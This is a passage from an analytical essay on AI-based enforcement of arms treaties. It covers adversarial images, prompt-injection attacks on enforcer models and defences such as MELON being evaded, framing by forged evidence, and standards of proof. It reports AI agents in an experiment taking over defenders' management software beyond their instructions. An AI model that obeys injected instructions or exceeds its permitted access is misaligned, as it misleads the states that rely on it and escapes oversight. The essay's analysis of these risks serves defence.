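However, a certified label can still be wrong, as when a model mistakes a grain silo for a missile silo. The guarantee usually covers only small changes to an image, so it does not protect against a wooden decoy. Models designed for certification also tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. Some certificates cover the wrong error. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) certifies object detectors only against patches that hide objects, but B needs a guarantee that no patch of a given size can make the detector report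 an object that is not there.

**Using several different models** helps less than one might expect, because attacks often work on models that the attacker never studied. Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. A second model would therefore have stopped between 19% and 56% of them. Attacks that had beaten the weaker Qwen3 VL model never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so adding a strong model to a weak one is much more useful than the reverse. Requiring every model to agree before finding a violation would also let B hide a real one by fooling any one of them.

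**Human review** works better against framing than against hiding. If C alters a photograph of houses so that the AI reports a missile base, an analyst who opens the photograph will see houses. This makes an adversarial example easier to expose than a good AI-generated fake, which looks like a missile base to people too. But if B hides a missile base, the AI raises no alarm, so the analyst has no reason to look. Analysts could check a random sample of the images that the AI cleared, but a 1% sample would include any particular hidden base only one time in 100.

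Reviewers also have to look at the original evidence. The contest attacks succeeded partly because the agent's final answer looked normal. Dziemian and colleagues think that the full logs of an agent's actions are too long and complex for most people to check. An official who reads only the AI's summary of the trade report would see a confident finding about B's vaccine plant, but not the hidden instruction that led to it.

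### Does inspection make the enforcer easier to fool?

A critic of automated enforcement could use these results to argue that states could easily fool any enforcer they would accept. States will not submit to an enforcer unless they can inspect it, and by inspecting it they learn how the model works, which makes attacks easier.

States would insist on some inspection. A has good reason to check that B has not planted a trigger in a machine that can punish A, but it does not need its own copy of the model to do so. Inspectors could examine the training data and run their own test cases on a sealed computer that both states guard. They would leave with the results but not the model's weights. A digital fingerprint of the weights would later confirm that the enforcer was still using the same model.

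Arms control offers a precedent for limited inspection. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. They used an instrument that measured neutrons and disrupted the site as little as possible. Experts could check the neutron readings against an objective standard, but Fujimoto and Benz argue that nobody can yet examine a model's internal workings and produce evidence that all AI experts would accept. A might therefore remain unsatisfied after sealed testing, or even with a full copy of the weights.

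Inspection makes an enforcement AI easier to attack, but secrecy may protect it less than critics of inspection assume. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different, hidden request and checks whether it tries to take the same actions. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this check and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Fu and colleagues misled GPT-5-mini at least half the time without access to its internal workings.

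Secrecy can also fail without A or B noticing. If C's spies stole a secret model, C could practise attacks on it for months while A and B went on trusting it. When A and B can both examine the model, each has a reason to look for flaws the other might exploit, and they can repair them before the enforcer is in use. But A is B's rival, and its inspectors could use what they learn to frame B. A sealed computer reduces this danger by limiting and recording the number of test inputs, since many of the strongest attacks depend on repeated tries with feedback.

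The critic also overlooks that C has to get its altered image into the enforcer's data before the model can misread it. Suppose C has a 5% chance of doing that undetected, and inspection raises the chance that the image then fools the model from 76% to 95%, as in the MELON test. The chance of a false finding then rises from 3.8% to about 4.8%. If the designers halve C's chance of inserting the image, for example by having satellites sign their pictures, the chance of a false finding falls to about 2.4%, even with full inspection.

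These odds are invented and cover a single attempt. They would be much worse for an enforcer that reads documents from the open web, where C can insert whatever it likes. If such an enforcer also punished states based on one model's reading, the critic would be right, because C would only have to fool that model.

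## Framing a rival to provoke its punishment

Fooling an enforcer takes money and skill, and C might get caught, so C will try only if it gains enough from B's punishment. A false flag operation is an act that its author stages so that someone else gets the blame, and the author may only want to escape punishment. A catalytic provocation is an act by a third party meant to set two other states against each other, and it need not involve deception. For example, C could steal genuine proof that B had broken the treaty and openly pass it to A. C would be doing both if it set off an explosion near B so that the enforcer punished B and A and B turned against each other.

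### Two staged attacks in 1939

On 26 November 1939, someone shelled the Soviet village of Mainila, about 800 metres from the Finnish border. In *Note of M. Molotov, Commissar for Foreign Affairs* (1939), the Soviet foreign minister told Finland's envoy that seven shots from Finnish territory had killed four soldiers and wounded nine. Historians have since concluded that the Soviet Union fired the shots itself.

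Finland could contradict the charge at once because its border guards had logged the shots as they happened. The Finnish envoy replied the next day, in *Note of M. Yrjö-Koskinen, Finnish Minister at Moscow* (Yrjö-Koskinen, 1939), that the gun had been on the Soviet side, 1.5 to 2 km south-east of where the shells landed. He suggested that a Soviet exercise had gone wrong and proposed a joint inquiry. The American diplomat Thurston reported the reply to Washington in *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Thurston) to the Secretary of State*. A note to his telegram records Finnish Field Marshal Mannerheim's statement that the nearest Finnish artillery was 20 km from the border.

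Moscow used the accusation to get out of its non-aggression pact with Finland, which by Finland's account neither country could renounce before the end of 1945. On 28 November Molotov declared that Finland was systematically violating the pact and that the Soviet Union was therefore no longer bound by it. Yrjö-Koskinen answered that the pact required a conciliation commission for this kind of dispute, and offered neutral arbitration as an alternative. He received no reply. A Soviet statement in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *War with Finland* called Finland's denial "insolent" and treated it as further evidence of hostility.

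The Red Army invaded on 30 November, and the League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union two weeks later. Decades later, the Russian historian Pavel Aptekar found that the daily reports of Soviet troops in the area listed no casualties for the time of the shelling.

Germany had staged a similar incident that August. In *Statement Alfred Naujocks*, part of the Nuremberg trial record reproduced by PHDN (1945), Naujocks said that the SS security chief Reinhard Heydrich ordered him to fake a Polish attack on the radio station at Gleiwitz, a German town near the border. He said Heydrich wanted "actual proof" of Polish attacks for the foreign press. Naujocks was to seize the station with five or six men and have a Polish speaker broadcast a call to strike down Germans. By his account, the head of the Gestapo supplied a condemned prisoner to leave at the scene. For another incident, the Gestapo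 planned to kill 12 or 13 prisoners by injection, add gunshot wounds, and show reporters the bodies in Polish uniforms.

The raid took place on the evening of 31 August, and Germany invaded Poland the next morning. Prosecutors at Nuremberg presented Naujocks's confession more than six years later. Hitler had expected that exposure would not matter. TracesOfWar's *Gleiwitz incident* reports that he told his generals on 22 August that nobody would ask the victor whether he had told the truth.

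Neither incident was a catalytic provocation, because each government wanted to fight the war itself. In both cases the forger was also the accuser and decided how to respond. A neutral enforcer would have made that decision instead. At Mainila, it could also have located the gun with microphones on both sides of the border. The Gleiwitz forgery would have been harder to detect, because a system that relied on recordings, photographs and police reports would have received the false evidence Heydrich had prepared.

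### Malware that pointed to North Korea

In February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reports that American officials concluded that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, carried out the attack using North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was an easy suspect because it was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures.

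The program also contained a forged clue. Software tools often leave a hidden record of themselves in the files they build, and the record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from malware by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. About a month after the attack, researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that the record described older tools than the ones that had built the program, so someone had copied it in. An enforcer that compared only these records would have found an exact match with North Korean malware.

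Russia may only have wanted to avoid blame, since there is no public evidence that it hoped to start a conflict between the two Koreas. But an attacker who did want that could use the same technique, and AI may make it easier. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to imitate five hacking groups that analysts link to Russia, China and North Korea. In the ten trials where the agents broke into a simulated company network, 55% to 80% of the techniques they used appeared in the published profile of the group they were imitating.

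This result falls short of a successful framing because different groups share many techniques, so an overlap with one profile does not rule out the others. In eight of the ten trials, the agents also took over the defenders' own management software to control the network, which none of the profiles had told them to do. Investigators who noticed this might have suspected an AI agent instead of a particular government. The result is still a good reason for an enforcer not to identify a culprit from its methods alone, because anyone can read the published profiles.

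### Catalytic war

Cold War strategists worried about a nuclear version of this problem. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn discussed "catalytic war", in which a third country deliberately starts a war between the two main powers. For example, a smaller nuclear state might fire a missile at an American city from a submarine and hope that Washington would blame Moscow. The plan could work only if Washington retaliated before it found out who had fired.

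Outsiders can also push two states towards conflict by accident. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action against Iraq, hackers broke into American military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. Baliga and colleagues recount that investigators first blamed Iraq and that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. They had forged no evidence against Iraq, but American officials already expected an Iraqi attack.

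Recent writers have applied the idea to AI. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* argues that less sophisticated groups probably can't provoke a nuclear war today, but that AI will make this easier by helping them distort the information leaders receive. In NTI's *Risky Business*, a researcher named Johnson describes how such groups might spread conspiracy theories, or use AI-assisted hacking to damage early-warning satellites and radars.

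These scenarios are hypothetical, and fake news alone seems unlikely to start a nuclear war. In the missile scares of 1979 and 1980, officers saw convincing displays of a mass attack but still checked whether the sensors had detected anything. Provoking an automated enforcer could be much easier, because C would only have to supply evidence that crossed the decision threshold, not persuade a president to risk national destruction. The same evidence might also start a quarrel between A and B, because an innocent B would probably suspect A of framing it.

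### When forging pays

C gains on average from forging evidence if:

S × G > E × P + K

Here S is the chance that the enforcer punishes B, and G is what that punishment is worth to C. E is the chance that someone exposes C, P is how much exposure would harm C, and K is the cost of the operation. C can succeed and still be exposed, for instance if the enforcer punishes B in March and investigators trace the forgery to C in June.

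Suppose G is 100, P is 50 and K is 2, in arbitrary units. With a 20% chance of success and a 30% chance of exposure, C expects to gain 20 and lose 17, so C does better by forging the evidence. If the chance of exposure rises to 40%, the expected loss rises to 22 and C does better by leaving B alone. The break-even chance of exposure is 36%.

Exposure deters C only if it harms C. C never joined the treaty, so the enforcer may have no way to penalise it. If P were zero, C would gain from forging whenever its chance of success was above 2%, however good the investigators were. The Soviet Union was close to this position in 1939. Finland disputed the Soviet account of the Mainila shelling within a day and the League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union within three weeks, but the Red Army kept fighting and Finland had to give up territory the following March.

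The treaty's designers also influence G, because G depends on how much the penalty hurts B. If a milder penalty halved G, C would expect to gain only 10 and lose 17.

### How forgery limits certainty

Even evidence that exactly matches a real violation cannot make an enforcer certain of one if a forgery could produce the same evidence. By Bayes' theorem, evidence that is equally likely under two explanations does not change the odds between them. If real violations are twice as likely as such forgeries, an enforcer who sees this evidence can be only two-thirds sure that the violation is real.

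To be 95% sure, the enforcer would need real violations to be 19 times as likely as perfect forgeries. To be 99% sure, it would need them to be 99 times as likely.

Deterring real violations makes this problem worse. Suppose A and B together carry out one secret nuclear test a decade, and C produces one perfect forgery every 20 years. Evidence that perfectly matches a test then has a two in three chance of being real. If the enforcer cuts secret tests to one a century and C keeps forging at the same rate, that chance drops to one in six.

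The limit applies only to the evidence that C has managed to fake. Suppose inspectors would find radioactive debris after 90% of real tests but only 1% of C's forgeries. Finding debris would raise the odds of a real test from 2:1 to 180:1. Finding none would make the odds about 5:1 against a test. Kaspersky's researchers made the same kind of advance when they turned from the matching record to the code around it.

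### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

Baliga and colleagues modeled mathematically how states behave when a victim cannot be sure who attacked it. One of several potential attackers may get an opportunity to strike. The victim then sees an imperfect signal, which may miss the attack, point to the wrong attacker or appear when nobody attacked. The victim benefits from retaliating but suffers a loss if it hits an innocent state, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough of a suspect's guilt. As in the inspection game, a potential attacker weighs its gain against how much attacking raises its risk of punishment.

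The central result is that potential attackers encourage one another, even without contact. If North Korea starts hacking more often, it becomes the likelier culprit behind any given attack, so Russia comes under less suspicion and can hack with less fear of retaliation. Wolitzky told MIT News that a country that always blames Russia and China lets North Korea and Iran act with impunity.

Better information usually helps the victim. Fewer false alarms always improve deterrence in the model, and so does detecting more attacks if the victim can identify who carried them out. But detecting more attacks can backfire if the new detections point to the wrong state. Baliga and colleagues give an invented example in which Iran is the victim, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. It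 then learns to detect them all, but the newly detected third look Saudi:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran misses | 1 in 3 | None |
| Israeli attacks that look Saudi | None | 1 in 3 |
| Iran's confidence when an attack looks Israeli | 76% | 67% |
| Iran's confidence when an attack looks Saudi | 100% | 50% |
| Share of opportunities in which Israel attacks | 80% | 100% |
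| Share of opportunities in which Saudi Arabia attacks | 50% | 100% |

The 76% comes from Bayes' theorem. Israel attacks in 80% of its opportunities, and two thirds of those attacks look Israeli, which gives 0.53. Saudi Arabia attacks in 50% of its opportunities, and a third of those attacks look Israeli, which gives 0.17. Iran's confidence that Israel is to blame is therefore 0.53 ÷ (0.53 + 0.17).

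After the change, most attacks that look Saudi are Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. This makes Iran less confident that attacks that look Israeli come from Israel, so it stops retaliating against Israel too, even though it now detects more attacks.

An automated enforcer could avoid this collapse if it were committed in advance to keep punishing whichever state the signal pointed to. In the example, Israel and Saudi Arabia would then attack no more often than before, but about 62% of the penalties on Saudi Arabia would be for Israeli attacks.

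Finding a conclusive clue can also backfire. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. Finding the code in an attack proves North Korea's guilt, but its absence makes an attack that otherwise looks North Korean less convincing, so the United States hesitates to retaliate. In the numerical version of this example, North Korea attacks in a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter. An enforcer's designers could create the same problem by adding a definitive test that rarely gives a result.

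In the model, committing to a response in advance makes attacks less likely, but the best commitment doesn't always involve more punishment. In one example, a weak signal is equally likely with or without an attack, while a strong signal is three times as likely with an attack as without one. A victim that has not committed retaliates half the time after either signal, because it expects attacks to be common. The best commitment is to ignore the weak signal and retaliate 75% of the time after the strong one. This suits an automated enforcer, which could follow the rule even when an angry government would want to act on the weak signal.

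The model also predicts that, other things being equal, a forger will imitate a state that attacks often or one whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against such a state is more believable. If B has broken the treaty before, C has more reason to frame it. An enforcer that uses past violations to estimate the base rate may make fewer honest errors, but it also helps C choose a target.

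The model leaves out a motive that matters for catalytic provocation, because its attackers gain nothing when the victim punishes someone else. They want to harm the victim and escape retaliation, which describes Russia at the Olympics better than it describes C, which wants the enforcer to punish B. In the model, a victim that is more willing to retaliate always deters more attacks, but if C profits from B's punishment, that willingness can give C more reason to attack.

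### Does automation make framing more attractive?

A critic of automated enforcement can argue that it helps forgers because its response is predictable. If the treaty sets out which readings count as a nuclear test, C knows what to fake. C also knows that no minister will ask why B would test a weapon a week before a summit, or decide against punishing B.

Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) found in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* that a defender who cannot reliably identify attackers sometimes gains by sending unclear signals about its ability to retaliate. An enforcer that publishes its penalties mostly gives up that option.

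Predictability raises S in the forger's calculation. If it raises C's chance of success from 20% to 30%, the expected gain rises to 30. The enforcer would then need a chance of exposure above 56%, up from 36%, to make forging a loss. With these numbers, each extra percentage point in the chance of success requires two extra points in the chance of exposure to offset it.

The case against the critic is that human decisions are sometimes predictable too. The teenagers in 1998 benefited from American suspicion of Iraq, and a forger who understands A's fears could exploit them deliberately. An enforcer that applied one rule to every state would not blame B just because A disliked it. It would also limit what C could gain to the treaty's penalty on B, whereas an angry government might go to war with B.

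Automation could also make framing more likely to be exposed. If several states' instruments send data to one system, it could quickly check which ships were near an explosion and whether all the readings fit one event. It is less clear whether AI will help investigators or forgers more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that AI may improve attribution by processing large amounts of complex information, or weaken it by imitating someone else's style of attack.

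Tracing protects B only if it finishes before the penalty. The false clue in Olympic Destroyer survived for about a month. An enforcer that relied on it and acted within a day might have punished North Korea, while one that waited six weeks could have used Kaspersky's findings. The critic is therefore right about an enforcer that acts within hours on evidence that C can produce from a distance. The critic's argument is much weaker if the enforcer has to wait for an independent investigation and can penalize C for the forgery.

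### When a guilty state says it was framed

If C can frame B convincingly, B can also carry out a real test and blame C. In 2009, researchers traced a spying operation called GhostNet to computers in China. They said the Chinese government might be responsible, but that another state might also be operating from inside China to mislead investigators. Baliga and colleagues suggest that such doubts help explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for attacks that appear Chinese. China's reputation makes it a good target for framing, which makes its denials more believable.

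C's ability to forge evidence might protect B even if C never forges anything. Suppose the enforcer believes that real tests are only twice as likely as perfect forgeries, and the treaty requires it to be 95% sure. B could then carry out any test that C was able to imitate perfectly, and the enforcer would never have enough evidence to punish B. If the treaty required only 60%, the enforcer would punish B for the real tests, but also for every perfect forgery.

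An accused state's behaviour can shift these odds. Finland offered a joint inquiry, conciliation and arbitration within three days of the accusation, whereas a guilty state might have tried to avoid all three. Suppose 80% of guilty states refuse an inspection but only 20% of innocent ones do, perhaps because they have unrelated military secrets. B's refusal would then raise the odds of guilt from 2:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%, which is still below a 95% threshold.

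B could also deliberately leave a mismatched clue at the scene of its own test, so that it could later claim it was framed. Investigators exposed the forgery in Olympic Destroyer because one clue did not fit the rest. If the enforcer dismissed every case with signs of tampering, B could use the same method to escape punishment again. The enforcer would have to determine whether anyone except B could have produced the remaining evidence, such as fresh bomb debris deep in the rock under a guarded military site.

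## How certain an enforcer must be before it acts

Ordinary errors, ambiguous events and forgeries all leave some doubt about what B did, so an enforcer that waited for certainty would never punish anyone. Its designers have to choose a decision threshold, and the right choice depends on how much harm wrongful punishments and missed violations each do.

Let p be the probability that B broke the treaty. Let I be the harm of punishing B if it is innocent, and M the harm of letting B off if it is guilty. If the enforcer punishes B, the expected harm from error is (1 − p) × I. If it does nothing, the expected harm is p × M. Punishing B is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × I, which simplifies to:

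p > I ÷ (I + M)

Only the ratio of the two harms matters:

| How bad wrongly punishing B is, compared with missing a violation | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | 33% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 3 times worse | 75% |
| 9 times worse | 90% |
| 19 times worse | 95% |
| 99 times worse | 99% |

In the earlier example, when air samples confirmed a seismic alarm, the alarm was real about 45% of the time. That is too low for a penalty even if the two errors are equally bad. A third independent test raised the figure to about 99%, which would meet a 95% threshold.

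The formula covers one case at a time, so designers have to include later effects in I and M. Punishing innocent states weakens deterrence and rewards forgers, which adds to I, while letting a guilty state off encourages others to cheat, which adds to M. A harsher penalty also raises I, so a treaty may need different thresholds for different penalties.

### What the International Court of Justice has required

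The International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between states, has never expressed its standard of proof as a number. Its first case arose in October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the Court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5, according to its summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*. Britain had no direct proof that Albania knew about the mines, but the Court accepted indirect evidence that left "no room for reasonable doubt".

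Britain also claimed that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help. The Court rejected this because a charge of "such exceptional gravity" required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here". *Corfu Channel Case*, a comment in a law journal, notes that the Soviet judge, Krylov, would not have condemned Albania. He wrote that "one cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities."

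In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. It set no standard of proof and simply called the evidence on several points "insufficient", as Judge Rosalyn Higgins later complained in a separate opinion (International Court of Justice, 2003).

Higgins was writing about the Oil Platforms case, which is the closest of these to automated enforcement because the United States used force first and had to prove its case afterwards. *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), the Court's summary, sets out the events. On 16 October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. Three days later, the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. On 14 April 1988, an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, hit a mine, and four days later the United States attacked two more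 groups of platforms.

More than 15 years after the attacks, the International Court of Justice (2003) decided that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for either the missile or the mine. The satellite photographs were not clear enough to show Iranian missile equipment at the supposed launch site, and nobody had recovered fragments of the missile. A Kuwaiti officer said he had seen it fly overhead, but he gave his statement ten years later, and the Arabic version left out the direction of flight. The United States also cited shipping publications that blamed Iran. The Court did not know their sources, and repeated its warning from the Nicaragua case that many reports drawn from a single source have no more value as evidence than that source.

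The evidence about the mine was stronger. Other mines found nearby had serial numbers that matched those of known Iranian mines, including some found aboard an Iranian ship. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and noted that Iraq had been laying mines too. Higgins considered the evidence weighty "on any test". She objected that the Court had not said how strong the evidence needed to be, so nobody could tell why it was insufficient.

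To use invented numbers, suppose that before anyone found the matching mines, the odds that Iran was responsible were even, and that such a find was ten times as likely if Iran had laid the mine that hit the warship as if it had not. The probability that Iran was responsible would then be 91%, which meets a 90% threshold but not a 95% one. Evidence of that strength could be described as "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" under either threshold.

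The Court also held that the attacks were not a necessary response, so better evidence alone would not have justified them. But Iran won no compensation, because the Court found that the attacks had not violated the trade treaty under which Iran had sued.

The Court used stricter language in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's claim that Serbia had committed genocide during the war of 1992 to 1995. Its two main requirements, quoted in Opinio Juris' *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026), were that the evidence had to be "fully conclusive" and that a pattern of killings could prove an intent to destroy a group only if that was "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn". The legal scholar Craig Martin points out in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (2026) that people often confuse these requirements. A court could relax its rule about inferring intent and still demand conclusive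 proof of the killings.

Bosnia met the standard only for the Srebrenica massacre of 1995. The Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish that genocide, but not for committing it. For those two failures, the Court required only "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation".

The most recent ruling, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), concerned military operations against the Rohingya minority in 2017. On 19 November 2026, the Court found for the first time that a state had committed genocide, as AFP reported in *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Marko Milanovic notes that the Court again required "fully conclusive" evidence and said that the necessary certainty depends on how serious the allegation is. He sees no practical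 difference between this standard and the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

The judges voted nine to six, disagreeing about what the same evidence proved even though the standard of proof was strict. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), the dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but they thought an intent to destroy the group was only one reasonable explanation, alongside forced displacement and collective punishment.

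### Should a graver charge need stronger proof?

According to Higgins, there was general agreement that a graver charge requires more confidence in the evidence. The threshold formula supports this only in part. A graver charge usually makes it worse to condemn an innocent state, but also worse to miss a guilty one. If I and M both double, the threshold stays the same.

The principle makes more sense for a court that rules years after a war, when its judgment can do little to stop the violation. An enforcer meant to prevent B from building a superweapon may have a very large M, which would justify a lower threshold for a graver charge. But the gravest violations are often the rarest, so an enforcer may need stronger evidence to reach the same probability.

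### Lower standards for investigators and inspectors

The chemical weapons investigators who blamed Syria for the sarin attacks at Ltamenah used a lower standard than the Court, "reasonable grounds to believe". That standard suits a body that reports facts and leaves the response to others, but governments can still impose a penalty based on its reports. After the first report on Ltamenah in 2020, the organisation's executive council made demands that Syria did not meet, and in April 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights.

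UN investigators in Myanmar also used "reasonable grounds". EJIL: Talk! reports that the Court treated their findings with some caution for this reason, although it considered their methods rigorous. The Court gave considerable weight to a second UN body that had collected evidence to the criminal standard. An enforcer that reads such reports would need to record the standard behind each finding. If it treated every official finding as proven, it could impose a penalty based only on reasonable suspicion.

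Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that the state has diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The board does not have to find that a diversion probably happened. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, because Iran had for years failed to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The board did not decide whether Iran was building a bomb, so an enforcer that had to be 90% sure of that before acting would have applied a different test.

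### Why judges avoid numbers

Higgins thought the Court had mainly aimed to keep its freedom to weigh the evidence in each case. Bills, in a thesis at Lund University, contrasts the "conclusive" proof the Court requires for grave allegations with its flexible approach elsewhere. Vague wording also helps judges from different legal traditions agree on a judgment, since some learned to ask whether the evidence personally convinces them and others to compare it with a fixed standard.

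A court would also find it awkward to defend a numerical level of certainty. If it announced that it was 92% sure a state had committed genocide, it would be admitting an 8% chance that it had condemned an innocent state, and lawyers would ask how it had arrived at 92%.

But avoiding numbers hides disagreement. In 1978 the American judge Jack Weinstein asked judges in his New York court what probability "beyond a reasonable doubt" meant. Their answers ranged from 76% to 95%, so a verdict could depend on which judge heard the case. By the threshold formula, the lowest answer implies that convicting an innocent person is about 3 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and the highest implies that it is 19 times as bad.

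Writing a number into code would remove that variation and answer Higgins's complaint, because A and B would know in advance how strong the evidence had to be. The whole system could also be checked, because if the enforcer's probabilities are accurate and it acts only above 90%, fewer than one penalty in ten should fall on an innocent state over the long run.

The parties would lose the chance to notice that the agreed standard does not suit a case nobody expected. They could also lose the reasons for a decision. Iran could answer the claim that satellite photographs showed missile equipment by pointing out that the photographs were blurred. B could challenge a score of 0.93 only if the enforcer also disclosed the evidence behind it and how much each item had contributed.

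### Are the probabilities accurate?

A 90% threshold is useful only if the enforcer's probabilities are reliable. A classifier is calibrated if about 90% of the events it scores at 90% are violations, and likewise for every other score. Many models produce scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities but are not calibrated, and neural networks are often overconfident. Engineers can adjust the scores using labelled examples, but the adjustment may fail when events are unfamiliar or the mix of events differs from that in the examples.

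A different mix of events can by itself make a model's scores far too high. A model may be perfectly calibrated for a collection in which about a third of the events are nuclear explosions. If it then gives a score of 90% to a tremor under A or B, where only 1 in 100,000 tremors is a test, the correct probability is under 0.02%.

Engineers can correct scores for a known base rate, but they would struggle to check that the corrected scores are accurate. To confirm a score of 90% to within three percentage points, they would need about 380 events with that score, about 340 of them real violations. At one secret test a decade, collecting that many violations would take more than 3,000 years. Simulated tests could supply the missing data only if they resembled what a violator would do.

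A defender of automated enforcement can reply that human experts are no better. Their estimates of the chance that the Vela flash was a nuclear test ranged from over 90% to almost zero. Engineers can at least test parts of a model separately, for example by measuring how often air samplers detect a known release of xenon.

This is a good reply to anyone who would hand the decision to experts, but it does not make the model's score reliable. A safer rule would require the enforcer to estimate the probability of a violation under different reasonable assumptions, and to act only if the lowest estimate is above the threshold. If the estimates ran from 70% to 97%, an enforcer with a 90% threshold would do nothing. For a type of violation that nobody has ever observed, the range might be so wide that the enforcer could never act alone.

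### Can statistics prove an individual case?

Krylov's objection to condemning a state "on the basis of probabilities" would still apply even if every probability were accurate. Suppose a treaty bans dumping waste at sea, and 20 ships from 20 states cross the same stretch of water. Samples prove that exactly 19 of the ships dumped waste, but not which 19. Each ship is therefore 95% likely to have dumped waste, so an enforcer with a 90% threshold would punish all 20 states, although one of them is certainly innocent.

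In the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice held that other Iranian minelaying was not conclusive evidence that Iran had laid the mine that hit the *Samuel B. Roberts*.

One reply is that all evidence is statistical, which is true. A fingerprint is convincing only because two people's prints so rarely match, and a court that refused to rely on probabilities could never convict anyone. But this does not explain why punishing all 20 states seems wrong.

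A better explanation is that the evidence against each ship would be the same whether or not that ship had dumped anything. A clear photograph of one ship dumping waste is different, because it probably would not exist if the ship were innocent. The distinction matters for deterrence as well as fairness, because a state that expects the same penalty whatever its ship does has no reason to comply.

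The designers could therefore require at least one piece of evidence that would probably be missing if the accused state were innocent. A high base rate could then reduce how strong that evidence had to be, but could not justify a penalty by itself. Under this rule, however, all 19 guilty states would escape punishment unless someone found out which ships were theirs.

### Who decides how bad each error is?

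States may also disagree about I and M. Suppose state A fears state B's weapons and thinks wrongly imposing sanctions is only twice as bad as missing a nuclear test. It would want a threshold of 67%. If B depends heavily on trade and thinks wrongful sanctions are 19 times as bad, it would want 95%. An 80% probability of a violation would satisfy A but not B, even if they agreed on every fact.

Negotiating the threshold in advance should narrow this gap, because it would apply to both and neither knows which will be accused first. A might ask for less than 67% if it knew that only B would ever be accused. But the argument is weaker when the risks are unequal. If B has many more mines and earthquakes than A, it can expect more false alarms and has good reason to insist on a higher threshold.

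The treaty could adopt the most cautious state's threshold, but then any member could disable the enforcer by demanding 99.99% certainty. A and B could instead agree on a phrase such as "conclusive evidence" and leave its meaning open. Human judges can work with such a phrase, as the Court has for decades, but software needs a number or a procedure that produces one. An engineer would probably choose it if the negotiators did not.

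### Who has to prove what

The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be, while the burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short. At the International Court of Justice, the state that makes a claim must prove it. Just Security explains that an accused state has no legal burden and does not automatically lose if it offers no evidence. The United States did not prove that Iran fired the missile at the *Sea Isle City*, so the Court did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to have fired it.

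An automated enforcer might have no separate accuser, because the same system would collect the evidence and make the finding. Its designers would have to program the default, and under the threshold formula that default is clearly not to punish if the probability stays below the threshold.

B controls much of the evidence about what happens on its own territory. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court held that Albania's control over its waters neither proved that it knew about the mines nor shifted the burden of proof to Albania. But the Court was more willing to rely on circumstantial evidence because that control made direct proof hard for Britain to obtain.

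### What silence and refused access can imply

Courts have treated silence cautiously. The United States withdrew from the Nicaragua case before the main hearings, but the statute of the International Court of Justice still required the Court to satisfy itself that Nicaragua's claims were well founded. The problem is milder when a state takes part in a case but does not answer a particular point. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) describes a "prima facie" standard, under which the Court may treat evidence as conclusive if the other side has not rebutted it.

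The Court has also been reluctant to draw conclusions from missing documents. Serbia gave it military council records with parts blacked out, and in the Bosnian judgment the Court neither ordered Serbia to hand over the full text nor openly counted the gaps against it. Accusers withhold evidence too, as Britain did in the Corfu Channel case when it refused to produce naval orders on grounds of secrecy. The Court did not hold this against Britain.

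The European Court of Human Rights went further in July 2025, in a case about Russia's actions in Ukraine and the shooting down of Flight MH17. It required proof beyond a reasonable doubt but allowed strong inferences to provide that proof. It was also willing to draw inferences from Russia's failure to take part in the proceedings.

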